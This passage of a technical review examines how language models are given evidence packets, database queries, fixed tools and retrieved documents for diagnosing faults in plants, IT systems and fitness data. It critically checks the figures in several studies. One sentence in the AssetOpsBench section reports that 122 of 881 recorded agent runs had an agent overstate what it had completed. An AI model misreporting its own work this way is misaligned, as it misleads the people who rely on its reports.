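Suppose both flows are 1 unit, the hot side cools from 300 to 200 °C and the cold side warms from 180 to 280 °C. The residual is 100 − 100 = 0. If the sensor at the hot outlet reads 10 °C too high, the residual becomes 90 − 100 = −10. The nonzero residual shows that there is a fault but not where it is, since an error in any of the other sensors could also unbalance the equation. PRO-AID therefore uses several equations that depend on different sensors, and each fault unbalances a different combination of them.

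In the experiment, operators added 10 °C to the reading of one sensor at the hot outlet. About a minute later, five residuals had moved away from zero, a pattern that matched only a fault in that sensor. A program called the symbolic engine, which holds a knowledge graph of the sensors, components, equations and faults, selected the relevant facts for GPT-4's prompt. GPT-4 named the faulty sensor and explained that other faults were ruled out because they would have violated a different set of equations.

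Argonne National Laboratory announced this work in July 2024. According to the press release, quoted in Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, the symbolic engine limits what the model can say, "which acts to eliminate hallucinations".

The experiment does not establish that. It covers one deliberate fault and four published replies, and it includes no count of false statements. The symbolic engine controls GPT-4's input, but the paper describes no step that checks GPT-4's output. Dave and colleagues conclude that "care must be taken to constrain the LLM", which is more cautious than the press release.

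Two of the four replies show why. When asked about the faulty sensor, GPT-4 cited a rise in the average and spread of the sensor's readings as a possible sign of a fault. When asked about a healthy sensor, it again cited a rising average and spread, described the readings as "becoming less consistent over time", and then concluded that the sensor was working normally. Both conclusions were right, but the second does not follow from the evidence GPT-4 gave. GPT-4 may have taken that answer from PRO-AID's diagnosis instead.

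Argonne National Laboratory has also used PRO-AID with data from two US nuclear utilities and in simulator studies with plant operators, but its account of that work doesn't include an error rate for the explanations. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model would probably explain the statistics better.

*Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for detecting attacks on industrial control systems. A digital twin, a software model of the plant, raises the alarms, and a language model receives a summary of which limits the plant has broken, where and for how long. The language model cannot raise or cancel an alarm, so an operator will still get the warning if the explanation is wrong. A wrong explanation can still do harm, because the language model also suggests which stage an attack has reached, and an operator might act on that.

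### What the code leaves out

If the code that builds a packet misses something, the model usually cannot detect the omission. This is partly why EviRCA did worst on the online market. For 89.6% of the network faults it failed to diagnose there, the evidence did not include the faulty component, so a better model could not have diagnosed most of them from the cards. The figure was 8.5% on the bank and zero on the telecom system.

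Omissions can also come from harmless-looking arithmetic. IBM's code compares each gauge reading with the average and standard deviation of the whole series, including the reading itself. A single extreme value raises both. In a series of *n* readings, the largest z-score that any reading can have is

(*n* − 1) / √*n*

With ten readings, this is 9/3.16, or about 2.85. If the threshold were 3, a common choice, this test could never flag a reading, even if a bearing's temperature jumped from 60 to 600 °C. IBM's separate check for sudden changes might catch the jump. A model given the ten raw readings would probably notice it.

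Packets can reduce this danger by including their own limits. EviRCA marks which of a component's metrics are saturated and so can't rise to reveal a fault. The model can then request another series, including one that appears on no card, but only if it first infers that something may be missing.

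## Does it help to let the model query a structured record?

An evidence packet answers only the questions its designers expected. If an operator asks how often tank T1 came within 5 cm of its alarm last winter, a packet about this afternoon is no use, even though the historian holds every reading needed. The model could instead turn the question into a typed query for a database or tested code to carry out. This takes four steps:

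1. Software gives the model the question and a schema, which lists the kinds of record, their fields and the links between them.
2. The model writes a query that fits the schema.
3. The database runs the query, or rejects it if it is malformed.
4. The model puts the result into words.

The model no longer does any counting or arithmetic, but it still decides what to count.

### From a maintenance question to a number

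In Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, one sample question asks how many events a machine called CWC04009 had in 2019. The machine is a chiller, which produces cold water for a data center's cooling system. The records are in a knowledge graph, in which every chiller, sensor and event is a node. Suppose the graph holds these six events, which are made up for this example:

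| Machine | Event | Year |
|---|---|---|
| CWC04009 | Alert | 2018 |
| CWC04009 | Work order | 2018 |
| CWC04009 | Alert | 2019 |
| CWC04009 | Work order | 2019 |
| CWC04009 | Anomaly | 2019 |
| CWC04010 | Alert | 2019 |

The model writes a query in Cypher, a language for searching graphs:

`MATCH (e:Event) WHERE e.equipment_id = 'CWC04009' RETURN count(e)`

MATCH selects all the event nodes, WHERE keeps those that belong to the chiller, and RETURN counts them. The database returns 5, and the model writes, "Chiller CWC04009 had 5 events in 2019."

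The correct answer is 3. The query has no condition on the year, so it also counted the two events from 2018. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru print this query, perhaps shortened, for the question to show that a graph counts reliably. The database counted reliably, but it would return the same wrong answer every time. If events have a year field, adding `AND e.year = 2019` before RETURN fixes the query.

A graph also makes it easier to follow connections. A query can find which sensors can detect overheating by following the "monitors" links that lead to that failure. With separate files, the model would have to match a list of failures to a list of sensors itself.

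### Maintenance questions over documents

IBM researchers built a benchmark for questions of this kind, *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). They wrote its 141 tasks with reliability engineers over 18 months. The data include 2.3 million sensor readings from chillers and air-handling units, 4,200 work orders covering 11 years, and 53 entries on how equipment fails. Four specialist agents handle sensor data, failure modes, forecasting and work orders, and a supervising agent decides which to use.

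Another language model, Llama 4 Maverick, judged the results. GPT-4.1 did best, completing 65% of the tasks when it chose each step after seeing the result of the previous one. It completed 38% when it had to plan every step in advance.

One task is to forecast Chiller 9's energy use for the week of April 27, 2020. The chiller was switched off from April 20 to 25, so its power reading was 0.0. The expected answer is that the data are insufficient for a forecast. A program could correctly average those readings, get zero, and present that as the forecast.

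Calls to ready-made tools ran successfully more often than code the agents wrote themselves, but running successfully did not ensure a good answer. An automatic analysis of 881 recorded runs found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed.

### The same questions over a graph

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru used 139 of these tasks to test whether a graph would help. They converted the benchmark's files into 12,647 nodes, nearly all for work orders, alerts and anomalies. The model received the schema and some example queries, wrote a Cypher query, and had one chance to correct it if it failed to run.

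They also tried a version with no language model. Its keyword rules send each question to a program, called a handler, that they wrote for that type of question. The table compares both versions with the IBM result:

| Data and method | Model | Pass-or-fail score | Task completion, scored by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | GPT-4.1 | not reported | 65% |
| Graph, generated queries | GPT-4 | 82% | 66.5% |
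| Graph, generated queries | GPT-4o | 83% | 69.3% |
| Graph, generated queries | GPT-4.1 | 83% | 70.8% |
| Graph, hand-written handlers | none | 99% | not reported |

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru present the result as a rise from 65% to 82–83%, but those figures come from different scoring methods. On the more comparable measure, in the last column, GPT-4.1 gained about 6 points. That comparison is also imperfect, because GPT-4o judged the graph results and Llama 4 Maverick judged the document results.

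They also describe the improvement from 65% to 82% as a gain for the same model, GPT-4, but the 65% in Patel and colleagues' paper is for GPT-4.1, and GPT-4 is not among the seven models the paper tested.

GPT-4.1 was worse at fetching the right data with the graph, scoring 51% compared with 77% over documents. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru attribute the whole gap to tasks that require forecasting, which a database query cannot do. They count about 35 such tasks. Even if all of them scored zero, the remaining tasks would average about 68%, which is still below 77%.

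How the prompt described the graph mattered as much as the graph itself. With the first prompt, the model passed only 55% of the tasks. The schema in that prompt gave the wrong field names, so the model queried a failure's "properties" instead of its "name". Correcting the names raised the pass rate on questions about failure modes from 30% to 93%. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru revised the prompt twice and tested each version on the same 139 tasks, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new questions.

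The 99% is specific to this benchmark. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru wrote the handlers for its types of question, and in 53 of the 139 tasks the handler supplied built-in knowledge without querying the graph. In their words, "We wrote the answers." A plant with a few routine questions could do the same and get answers in a fraction of a second, but someone would have to write a handler for each new type of question.

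Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's company makes the graph database, Samyama. They did not test an ordinary database queried in SQL, so the advantage may come from querying structured records of any kind rather than from using a graph. The models are also old, with GPT-4 dating from 2023 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025. They acknowledge that newer agents, which are better at writing code to search files, may narrow the gap.

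### When the model writes the record

The benchmark also has 88 questions about ten kinds of equipment that are missing from the graph, such as electric motors and gas turbines. When a search for this equipment finds nothing, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru have a language model write commands that add the equipment, its likely failures and the sensors that could detect them. The database then answers the question from these new nodes.

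The model added 201 nodes for failures and sensors, and a language model judged 72 of the 88 answers (82%) acceptable. Most of the rest fell short because the model had left out failures.

This step turns the model's general knowledge into something that looks like a plant record. Suppose the model adds a vibration sensor to the graph because motors often have one. An engineer later asks how the plant would detect a worn bearing in motor M3, and the query returns the sensor. The answer agrees with the record, but M3 may have no such sensor. The system also keeps the new nodes for later questions, so one wrong guess can produce many wrong answers.

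Every added node carries the tag "LLM-derived", a simple form of provenance, or record of where data came from. The tag helps only if later queries retrieve it and the final answer mentions it. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru leave it to future work to check the new facts against an authority, such as an industry standard. Until someone does, it would be safer to keep these guesses in a separate graph.

### Letting the agent write its own program

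An agent can also write an ordinary program instead of a database query. *Transforming Wearable Data into Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents* (Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2024) describes PHIA, an agent Google built to answer questions about fitness tracker data. PHIA plans a step, writes Python code to analyze the user's tables, reads the output, and decides what to do next. It can also search the web.

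The team tested it on 4,000 questions with definite answers, such as the number of days in the past week on which the user exceeded 5,000 steps. All three methods they compared appear to have used the same model, Gemini Ultra 1.0:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Reading the tables as text | 22% |
| Writing one program | 74% |
| PHIA, working in several steps | 84% |

Newer models read data much better than this one did, so the gap between reading and programming is probably smaller now. Running code still helped GPT-5.4 considerably on WearableQA.

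Working in steps reduced code errors, which occurred in 19% of PHIA's responses that used code, compared with 40% for the single program. But a program can run without errors and still analyze the wrong thing. Data scientists who reviewed the code found no significant difference between the two methods in choosing the right columns, choosing the right dates or interpreting the question.

### AskWearables: eight fixed operations

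Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *AskWearables*, take a stricter approach. Their system, which their company SportsVision AI built and tested in November, does not let the model write arbitrary code. A planner, the language model Llama 3.3 70B, sees the question, the date and a list of 15 measures, but none of the user's data. It fills in a form with the measure, the period and one of eight operations:

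- get the latest value
- calculate a total, average, minimum or maximum
- find a trend
- compare with the user's normal range
- compare two periods
- count the days that meet a condition
- correlate two measures
- list workouts

Suppose a user asks on November 25 for the total steps over the previous seven days. The planner requests the total of "steps" from November 18 to 24. Tested code then adds up the steps from the recorded days. A separate set of rules determines how much detail to release, and the model that talks to the user receives a short packet. In one test case, the packet contained a total of 29,680 steps and a warning that this total covered only four of the seven days, so the true total was unknown.

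Mistral Small 3.1 correctly answered "unknown" from this packet, but it had answered 35,677 when given the full record. Llama 3.3 70B reported 29,680 as the total from the same packet, despite its warning.

Kodathala and colleagues compared the system with giving the model the user's whole 45-day record as text. They tested nine models on 100 questions about ten simulated people, whose true activity they knew. They also used 120 questions from PHIA's set that the eight operations can answer directly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with PHIA's questions scored as worded:

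| Model | Simulated people: full record | Simulated people: AskWearables | PHIA: full record | PHIA: AskWearables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98% | 100% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 96% | 100% | 65% | 45% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 82% | 98% | 43% | 50% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 92% | 65% | 46% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91% | 95% | 62% | 49% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78% | 99% | 51% | 50% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 72% | 94% | 40% | 45% |
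| Llama 4 Scout | 72% | 95% | 56% | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 98% | 55% | 55% |
| All nine | 83% | 97% | 56% | 50% |

On the simulated people, AskWearables was 14 points more accurate overall, and no model did worse with it. Part of that gain came from 37 runs in which a model with the full record reached its output limit before answering. Without those tasks, the gain was 11 points. Kodathala and colleagues also removed a question about trends, because the answer key defined a trend in much the same way as their own code, and the gain fell to about 7 points.

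The weakest models gained most, though the calculations may not be the only reason, because the planner is a larger model than some of those it helped. The best models, current in November 2026, could already answer nearly all these questions from the full record. None of the models could run its own code on the record, so the test does not show whether AskWearables would beat an agent like PHIA.

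Of the 29 wrong answers remaining in 900 runs, 28 came after the code had returned a packet. Some models received a week of sleep times that were all above six hours, then answered that the user had slept less than six hours on at least one night.

### Why AskWearables did worse on PHIA's questions

On PHIA's questions, six of the nine models were less accurate with AskWearables than with the full record. Kodathala and colleagues traced most of the errors to a few causes. In 191 of 1,080 runs, the user asked how many days met a condition, and the system computed the number, but its privacy rules allowed it to release only a yes or no. In another 108, the planner requested heart rate, which the user's permissions did not cover, although resting heart rate was available and would have answered the question.

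The fixed operations also rule out more than half of PHIA's 4,000 questions (2,163), which need something AskWearables does not offer, such as a median. On 60 of these, models using AskWearables correctly declined to answer in 84% of runs, compared with 48% for models with the full record. But the scoring favors AskWearables, because 26 of the 60 questions can be answered from the full record, and the test counted even a correct calculation as wrong.

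Kodathala and colleagues then changed the system in two steps. First, they let it release counts when users asked for them and suggest an available measure when permissions blocked the requested one. Then they gave its planner clearer dates for comparing periods. On 120 new PHIA questions, six open models averaged 55% both with the revised system and with the full record. Results differed widely between models. Llama 3.3 70B scored 60% with AskWearables and 45% without it, while gpt-oss-120b scored 52% with it and 70% without it.

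The revised system scored 40% against PHIA's own answer key, and the full record scored 47%. That key is flawed, because its answers cover eight days when a question asks about the last seven and count time in bed as sleep. For someone who walks 7,000 steps every day, it would give a weekly total of 56,000 steps instead of 49,000.

The team also tested the system on 152 questions about 16 real Fitbit users. The original system raised accuracy by 12 to 21 points for four of the six open models but lowered it by 8 to 11 points for the two gpt-oss models. After both changes, average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, and neither gpt-oss model was significantly worse than with the full record. This is weaker evidence than a test on new questions, because the team had seen the earlier results on these questions before writing the final prompt.

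### How much should the tool decide?

PHIA can write any program, while AskWearables offers eight operations. In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared similar options for root-cause analysis. Their agents investigated 375 deliberately caused failures in three online systems, using only metrics. Some agents wrote their own Python code, and others used ready-made tools that fetched metrics, analyzed them for anomalies, or returned a ranked list of likely causes.

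These are the results for Qwen3.7-Plus, the strongest of the four models:

| What the agent could use | Found the faulty service | Named the type of fault | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own Python code | 85.4% | 41.4% | 89 s |
| Tools that fetch metrics | 52.7% | 24.3% | 51 s |
| Tools that analyze metrics | 68.8% | 44.4% | 53 s |
| Tools that propose a diagnosis | 82.8% | 45.6% | 36 s |
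| All three kinds of tool | 78.0% | 49.0% | 49 s |

The diagnostic tools were nearly as accurate as free programming and took less than half the time. The three weaker models found the faulty service more often with any of the ready-made tool sets Luo and colleagues tried than with free programming. Qwen3-235B, for example, found it in 36% of cases with its own code and in 69% with all three kinds of tool. Fixed operations also helped weak models most in AskWearables.

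Extra tools can also lower accuracy. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, found the faulty service in 60% of cases when it could fetch and analyze metrics. Adding the diagnostic tools cut this to 46%, although the model used them in fewer than 1% of runs. Its investigations became longer and contained more invalid commands.

When Qwen3.7-Plus had both analysis and diagnostic tools, it abandoned a correct first suggestion in 9.3% of runs and corrected a wrong one in only 3.8%. In one case, the diagnostic tool correctly identified a network delay in a login service as the cause. An analysis tool then ranked a memory reading from the payment service as the most abnormal. The model concluded that the login service's delay was only a symptom and named the payment service as the cause instead.

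All four models come from Alibaba, so models from other developers may behave differently. Even the best setup named the type of fault in fewer than half of the cases. When agents running Qwen3.7-Plus used their own code, they identified none of the disk faults and mostly reported them as processor faults.

### The right number for the wrong question

The typical failure of this design is a valid query that answers a different question from the one the user asked. The chiller query that left out 2019 is one example, and the eight-day week in PHIA's answer key is another. A database rejects a query that names a field it doesn't have, but it cannot detect that the user meant another year. The result is a precise number from real data, so it looks more trustworthy than a model's guess. A check that compares the model's sentence with the query's result would also miss the error.

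Small changes to a prompt can cause this error. After Kodathala and colleagues' first revision of the prompt, the planner more often compared the wrong two weeks when users asked about last week and the week before. Correct answers to that question fell from 83 to 73 out of 90. Giving the planner the exact dates raised the number to 88. In the test with real Fitbit users, the planner sometimes examined 54 days of resting heart rate instead of the 28 requested, and reported a steady trend when the rate had risen.

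The same thing happens with diagnostic tools. Qwen3-235B shortened the period to be analyzed in about a third of its requests to one tool that combines evidence. The accuracy of the tool's first suggestion then fell from 83% to 53%, although the tool worked as designed.

The structure of a record can also cause errors. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's graph stores each event as two nodes, a general one and a specific one such as "work order", and links both to the machine. A query that counts every event node linked to a chiller would therefore report twice the true number of events.

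One defense is to show what the query covered. Ordinary code could turn the chiller query into a line such as "5 events for CWC04009, all years" and place it beside the model's answer. An operator who had asked about 2019 could then see the mistake. This works less well for complicated queries, which are harder to summarize in a line.

Another option is to let the agent ask what the user meant. When Patel and colleagues let their specialist agents ask the supervising agent questions, Llama 4 Maverick's task completion rose from 59% to 66%. The supervising agent can answer only from what the user has already written, so the user would still have to resolve any real ambiguity.

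Developers can also test the choice of query separately from the calculation. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports separate tests of a later Google system's analysis plans and code. Kodathala and colleagues wrote 16 questions with known dates to check their planner alone. It chose the right dates for 14 with the original prompt, 12 after the first revision and 15 after the second. Running this test before releasing the first revision could have shown them that it made the planner worse.

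## What does retrieving manuals, rules and past incidents add?

A query to the historian can return tank T1's level, but it cannot explain what a high level means or what an operator should do about it. Manuals, procedures and reports of past incidents hold that knowledge. Retrieval augmentation brings the relevant parts into the model's prompt, usually in four steps:

1. Software splits the documents into passages, often a few paragraphs long.
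2. It indexes the passages. For a keyword search, it records the words in each one. For a search by meaning, a neural network turns each passage into a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. It turns the user's question into a vector in the same way and finds the passages that match it best.
4. It inserts the top few passages into the prompt, and the model answers.

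A common measure of the match is cosine similarity. For vectors of length 1, this means multiplying the matching components and adding the results. Real vectors have hundreds of components, but two are enough for an example. Suppose an operator asks what to do about T1's level of 187.5 cm, and the question becomes (0.80, 0.60). T1's procedure, "Above 185 cm, check that the inlet valve has closed," becomes (0.60, 0.80). The procedure for a taller tank, T7, reads "At 187 cm, take no action" and becomes (0.88, 0.47). The scores are:

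T1's procedure: 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.96

T7's procedure: 0.80 × 0.88 + 0.60 × 0.47 ≈ 0.99

T7's procedure ranks first because its wording is closer to the question. If the software inserts only the best match, the model may generate an instruction for the operator to do nothing.

### What a manual cannot tell the model

The right procedure explains what a level above 185 cm in T1 means, but only the historian has the current level. An old incident report is riskier than a manual because it contains past readings. If the search returns a report that T1 stood at 189 cm last March, the model may give 189 cm as the current level.

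One solution is to fetch the two kinds of information separately. *WaterCopilot* (2026) describes an assistant for water managers that searches documents for background and calls software tools for live readings.

Records of the same system can also mislead an agent, even when they are only about an hour old. In *Causely* (2026), a company that sells diagnostic software tested the coding agent Codex on an online shop that had no active fault. When asked for the root cause of an incident, Codex found connection errors in the checkout logs and blamed a program that had restarted 74 minutes earlier.

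### The same evidence with different rules

Systems that add documents often change other things too, so it is hard to tell what the documents contributed. In July 2026, Gopal and Krishnan isolated the effect of written knowledge on OpenRCA. Ordinary code computed the anomalies once, and GPT-5.2 received the same anomalies and tools in every version. They put the whole rule document into each prompt, so the results didn't depend on a search finding the right rules.

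OpenRCA's online market runs as two deployments, CB1 and CB2. They have the same layout and the same 15 types of fault, but different failures. Gopal and Krishnan used 70 cases from CB1 to produce rules and tested them on 78 cases from CB2. They produced the rules in four stages:

1. GPT-5.2 diagnosed the CB1 cases without any rules.
2. Another agent received the correct answer to each case, along with the anomalies and GPT-5.2's reasoning. It worked backwards to find evidence for the correct answer.
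3. A mining agent wrote rules that would have helped. Each rule had to cite a specific reading, log entry or trace, and the software discarded any that did not. This left 429 rules.
4. The software grouped the rules by type of fault, and a model merged each group, leaving 158.

Under one rule, the model should diagnose heavy disk reads if a pod's disk reads jump from almost nothing to a very large volume, even if the processor is also overloaded.

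In one case from CB1, such a rule corrected GPT-5.2's diagnosis. Without rules, the model detected very large disk reads in the shop's shipping service but ruled them out as the cause because they began after the trouble in the checkout service, which it chose instead. The first abnormal reading was 2,410 MB for shipping and about 16 MB for checkout. With a hand-written rule that set a threshold of 100 MB, GPT-5.2 compared the two volumes and correctly chose shipping.

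Gopal and Krishnan compared the mined rules with two other documents. They wrote the manual rules themselves, with help from the coding assistant Claude Code, after inspecting some of the CB1 failures and their answers. For the control, GPT-5.2 wrote rules from the names of the faults and metrics alone, without seeing any data. These are the numbers of CB2 cases solved:

| Rules supplied | With the five-step procedure | Without the procedure |
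|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 78 (14.10%) | 22 of 78 (28.21%) |
| Control | 15 of 78 (19.23%) | not tested |
| Manual | 19 of 78 (24.36%) | not tested |
| Mined | 28 of 78 (35.90%) | 33 of 78 (42.31%) |

The control rules sounded plausible but often pointed to the wrong evidence. Of their 180 recommendations to check a particular metric, 53 named one that never appeared among the anomalies, compared with 1 of 168 for the mined rules.

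### Which gains were reliable

Testing many comparisons makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance, so Gopal and Krishnan corrected their p-values, which measure how likely chance alone is to produce a difference at least that large. Two of seven comparisons between sets of rules remained significant after the correction.

On CB2, the mined rules improved most clearly on having no rules (p = 0.008). Their lead over the control narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.06), and their lead over the manual rules was well short of it (p = 0.24). Even if the lead over the manual rules is real, the comparison favored the mined rules, which used all 70 CB1 cases, while the manual rules drew on 25 of the 57 half-hour windows that contained those cases.

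Manual rules produced the other significant gain, raising the score on the telecom system from 35.3% to 56.9% (p = 0.04). However, Gopal and Krishnan had based those rules on about 24 of the 51 test cases. On the 31 cases they could not link to the writing of the rules, the score still rose from 22.6% to 51.6%. But up to four of those cases may have influenced the rules, and without them the gain might not be significant.

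Removing the five-step procedure raised the score with the mined rules too, but no gain from removing it remained significant after correction. The procedure was to list every anomaly, group them, analyze each group, choose a cause (preferring the earliest anomaly) and review the choice.

Adding the mined rules and removing the procedure fixed some of the same errors. The rules added 17 solved cases when the procedure was present and 11 when it was absent. Of the 158 rules, 37 concerned when a fault began or how to choose between candidates, and seven explicitly warned against choosing the earliest anomaly. So part of what looks like knowledge about faults in the rules is a correction to the procedure's bad instructions.

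The rules also depended on having enough examples, so a plant would get the least help with its rarest faults. For the 12 fault types that had occurred at least four times on CB1, GPT-5.2 correctly named 57% of faults on CB2 with the mined rules, up from 25% without them. For the three types that had occurred only once or twice, accuracy was 12.5% with or without the rules.

Knowing the answers to earlier incidents helped much less. Gopal and Krishnan added agents that checked whether an anomaly was left over from a previous fault, and gave these agents the correct answers for earlier windows. This solved at most two more of the 78 cases.

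CB2 is almost a copy of CB1, so the rules may not help as much on a system with a different design.

### RCAFlow's knowledge base

In *RCAFlow*, Gao, Cai and Yang (2026) saw an even larger gain from written knowledge. They used a language model to turn the original OpenRCA agent's fault-handling rules into workflows. Each workflow specifies which steps must run in order, which are alternatives and which can run together, and lists the conditions and tools for its steps.

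During an investigation, a planner searches these workflows by meaning and adapts the best match to the task. If nothing matches well enough, it falls back on a set of standard examples plus the closest matches. The table gives the percentage of cases solved with DeepSeek-V3:

| Version | Bank | Online market | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete RCAFlow | 40.44% | 34.36% | 47.06% |
| Without the knowledge base | 12.50% | 10.14% | 15.69% |
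| Without the planner that searches it | 29.41% | 25.68% | 39.22% |
| With a few extra operating procedures | 43.38% | 36.49% | 49.02% |
| Original OpenRCA agent, with the same source rules | 7.35% | 5.41% | 5.88% |

RCAFlow solved only about a third as many cases without its knowledge base. But the original agent had the same source rules and did even worse, so the rules were not enough on their own. RCAFlow's knowledge base also sets the order of the investigation and describes the tools. Gopal and Krishnan point out that removing all of this at once cannot show how much the knowledge about faults contributed.

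### Adding context to sensor readings

*Making Sense of Sensors* (Rico and Larson, 2026), a study from the MIT Media Lab, tested ways of explaining a year of synthetic readings from household water tanks to people without technical training. Rico and Larson added statistical summaries, details of the sensor and information about how households use water to the model's prompt. Three language models rated the resulting answers as clearer and better grounded, with fewer inventions and contradictions. The same difficulty arises here, because the summaries are a kind of evidence packet and may account for some of the improvement.

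Rico's *AxolRAG* project compared an ordinary model, a fine-tuned model (one trained further on examples of the task) and a fine-tuned model with retrieved context. The model with retrieval did best, succeeding on 96.6% of tasks with synthetic data and 91.1% with real sensor data. The project page does not give the other two models' scores, so the size of the gain from retrieval is unclear.

Factory maintenance records contain a lot of context. Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues built an agent for analysts who monitor rotating machinery (*Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation*, 2025). Fewer than 20% of the alarms these analysts receive are informative, and cable and sensor faults cause many of the false alarms. The agent can search sensor recordings, analysts' notes and work orders, and it uses the notes to interpret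 similar signals.

The search also accounts for where each sensor sits on a machine, which helps with questions such as which sensor positions have had the most faults. Ordinary retrieval returns only the few best-matching passages, so a model cannot count all the faults from them. The agent can instead request the number of faults at each position and compare the results. An experienced analyst who helped evaluate the system found its support useful, but Löwenmark and colleagues call these results preliminary. The agent uses similar past cases to estimate when a part will need maintenance, and it has no reliable model of how the current fault will develop.

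Retrieval can also select from a person's own readings. In *Query-Conditioned Graph Retrieval for Contextualized LLM Reasoning in Personalized Wearable Data*, Lu, Abbasian and Rahmani (2026) linked health measures in a knowledge graph and retrieved those most relevant to each question. Language models and people preferred the resulting answers to those from standard retrieval and a simpler baseline about 70% of the time, though this does not show that the answers were true.

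The method could also leave out the one abnormal reading that matters when the question is yes-or-no, such as whether the user is stressed. For these questions it favors measures that have stayed normal, whereas for open questions, such as why the user feels stressed, it favors measures that have recently been unusual. It combines this preference with long-term links between the measures, but those links may not be enough to prevent the omission.

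### Retrieval or fine-tuning?

Engineers can also build knowledge into the model by fine-tuning it. Damarla and Zhu (2026) compared this with retrieval in *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*. They used multiple-choice questions from IBM Research about which sensor would reveal a given fault, or which fault could explain a given reading, in ten kinds of machine. They used 2,133 questions as examples and 534 as a test.

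Their retrieval method uses no language model to choose the answer. It compares each option with similar options from the example questions, some correct and some incorrect, and computes

score = average similarity to the two closest correct options − 0.75 × average similarity to the two closest incorrect options

Suppose the question is which sensor would detect a fault in a motor's windings. If the option "current" has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to correct examples and 0.4 and 0.2 to incorrect ones, its score is 0.85 − 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.63. If "oil debris" averages 0.4 for correct examples and 0.8 for incorrect ones, its score is −0.2, so the method chooses "current".

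These are the results on the original questions and on a version with changes such as rewording and extra wrong options:

| Method | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 59.2% | 27.3% |
| Search by meaning | 71.0% | 30.5% |
| Mostly meaning, with some keyword matching | 73.4% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B alone | 55.4% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a few solved examples | 54.5% | 19.5% |
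| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 88.0% | 43.1% |

Fine-tuning was the most accurate, but fine-tuning and retrieval both lost more than half their accuracy on the altered questions. Damarla and Zhu split the original questions at random, so many test questions probably resembled the examples closely. The alterations also included shuffling the options, but that cannot explain the fall for retrieval, which scores each option separately.

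The experiment did not test a language model with retrieved manuals. Also, Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and a larger model might already know many of the answers.

Retrieval is easier to keep up to date, because engineers can replace a document without retraining the model. In *RADIANT-LLM*, Ndum, Tao and colleagues (2026) chose retrieval for this reason in nuclear engineering, where guidance changes and systems stay in use for many years.

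### RADIANT-LLM and nuclear documents

RADIANT-LLM answers questions about nuclear safety, security and safeguards (measures that prevent nuclear material from being diverted to weapons). It stores its source documents on the user's computers and sends selected context to a language model. Its answers cite the title, page and figure so an engineer can check each one.

Ndum and colleagues tested the system with questions about designing storage facilities for used nuclear fuel. They broke each answer into separate claims and compared the claims with answers prepared by experts. As the store grew from a few documents to hundreds, scores for context precision and for recovering details from figures stayed between about 85% and 98%. Commercial chatbots without the system made more false statements and citation errors.

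Ndum and colleagues suggest that random variation in the model's output caused the brief dip when the store held about 100 sources. Alternatively, near matches in the new documents may have displaced better passages, as T7's procedure displaced T1's.

The test measured agreement with design guidance. A correct citation to a storage limit does not show whether a particular facility is within that limit.

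### When a similar incident is the wrong one

Manuals describe how a system should work, so they may not explain why it failed. *Leveraging Resolved Incident History for LLM-Assisted Software Bug Diagnosis* (2026) compared documentation with records of solved problems in a university's data repository. Diagnosis was 93% accurate when the search kept each symptom together with its cause and solution. The reported gains imply that accuracy was about 33% when retrieving separate passages and 53% with a knowledge graph built around the documentation. The best result comes from the paper's own system, which depends on new failures resembling old ones.

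Incidents with similar descriptions can have different causes. *TSGuard* (2025) examined wrong diagnoses by RCACopilot, an earlier system that searches past incidents, and found that RCACopilot had often retrieved incidents that sounded like the current one but were irrelevant to it. For example, a slow database and a slow network can both produce the report "payments time out", and a search that matches only the report cannot distinguish them.

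Near-identical incidents can also crowd other possible causes out of the prompt. *DQA* (2026) describes an IT support assistant that groups the retrieved cases by root cause and gives the model a count and some typical examples for each group, so that the prompt includes less common causes too.

A count is useful as a starting estimate, but it is not proof. Suppose that a stuck valve caused nine of T1's last ten high levels and a faulty transmitter caused the other. Before anyone checks, the odds are 9 to 1 in favor of the valve. An operator then watches the valve close normally, which is 20 times more likely if the transmitter is at fault:

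new odds for the valve = 9 × 1/20 = 0.45

The chance that the valve is at fault falls from 90% to 0.45/1.45, or about 31%. A model that treats the nine earlier incidents as proof would still send someone to repair the valve.

### Outdated, misplaced and unread documents

A search by meaning does not favor newer documents unless designers make it do so. If engineers lower T1's alarm from 190 to 185 cm, the old and new procedures will have almost the same vector, and the search may return either one. An earlier version of RADIANT-LLM introduced version gating, which restricts the search to current, authoritative sources. Version gating still relies on someone marking the old document as replaced.

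Procedures can also have gaps. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2025) points out that a runbook, a guide to resolving incidents, cannot list every possible problem and solution. The paper describes a system that reviews the runbook after an incident and suggests changes.

A filter is safer than a similarity score for preventing equipment mix-ups. In the T1 example, ordinary code could remove every passage that applies only to other tanks before the search begins. The filter needs accurate labels, and it would remove a T7 incident report that might have helped. A plant could instead keep such reports and label them clearly as coming from another tank.

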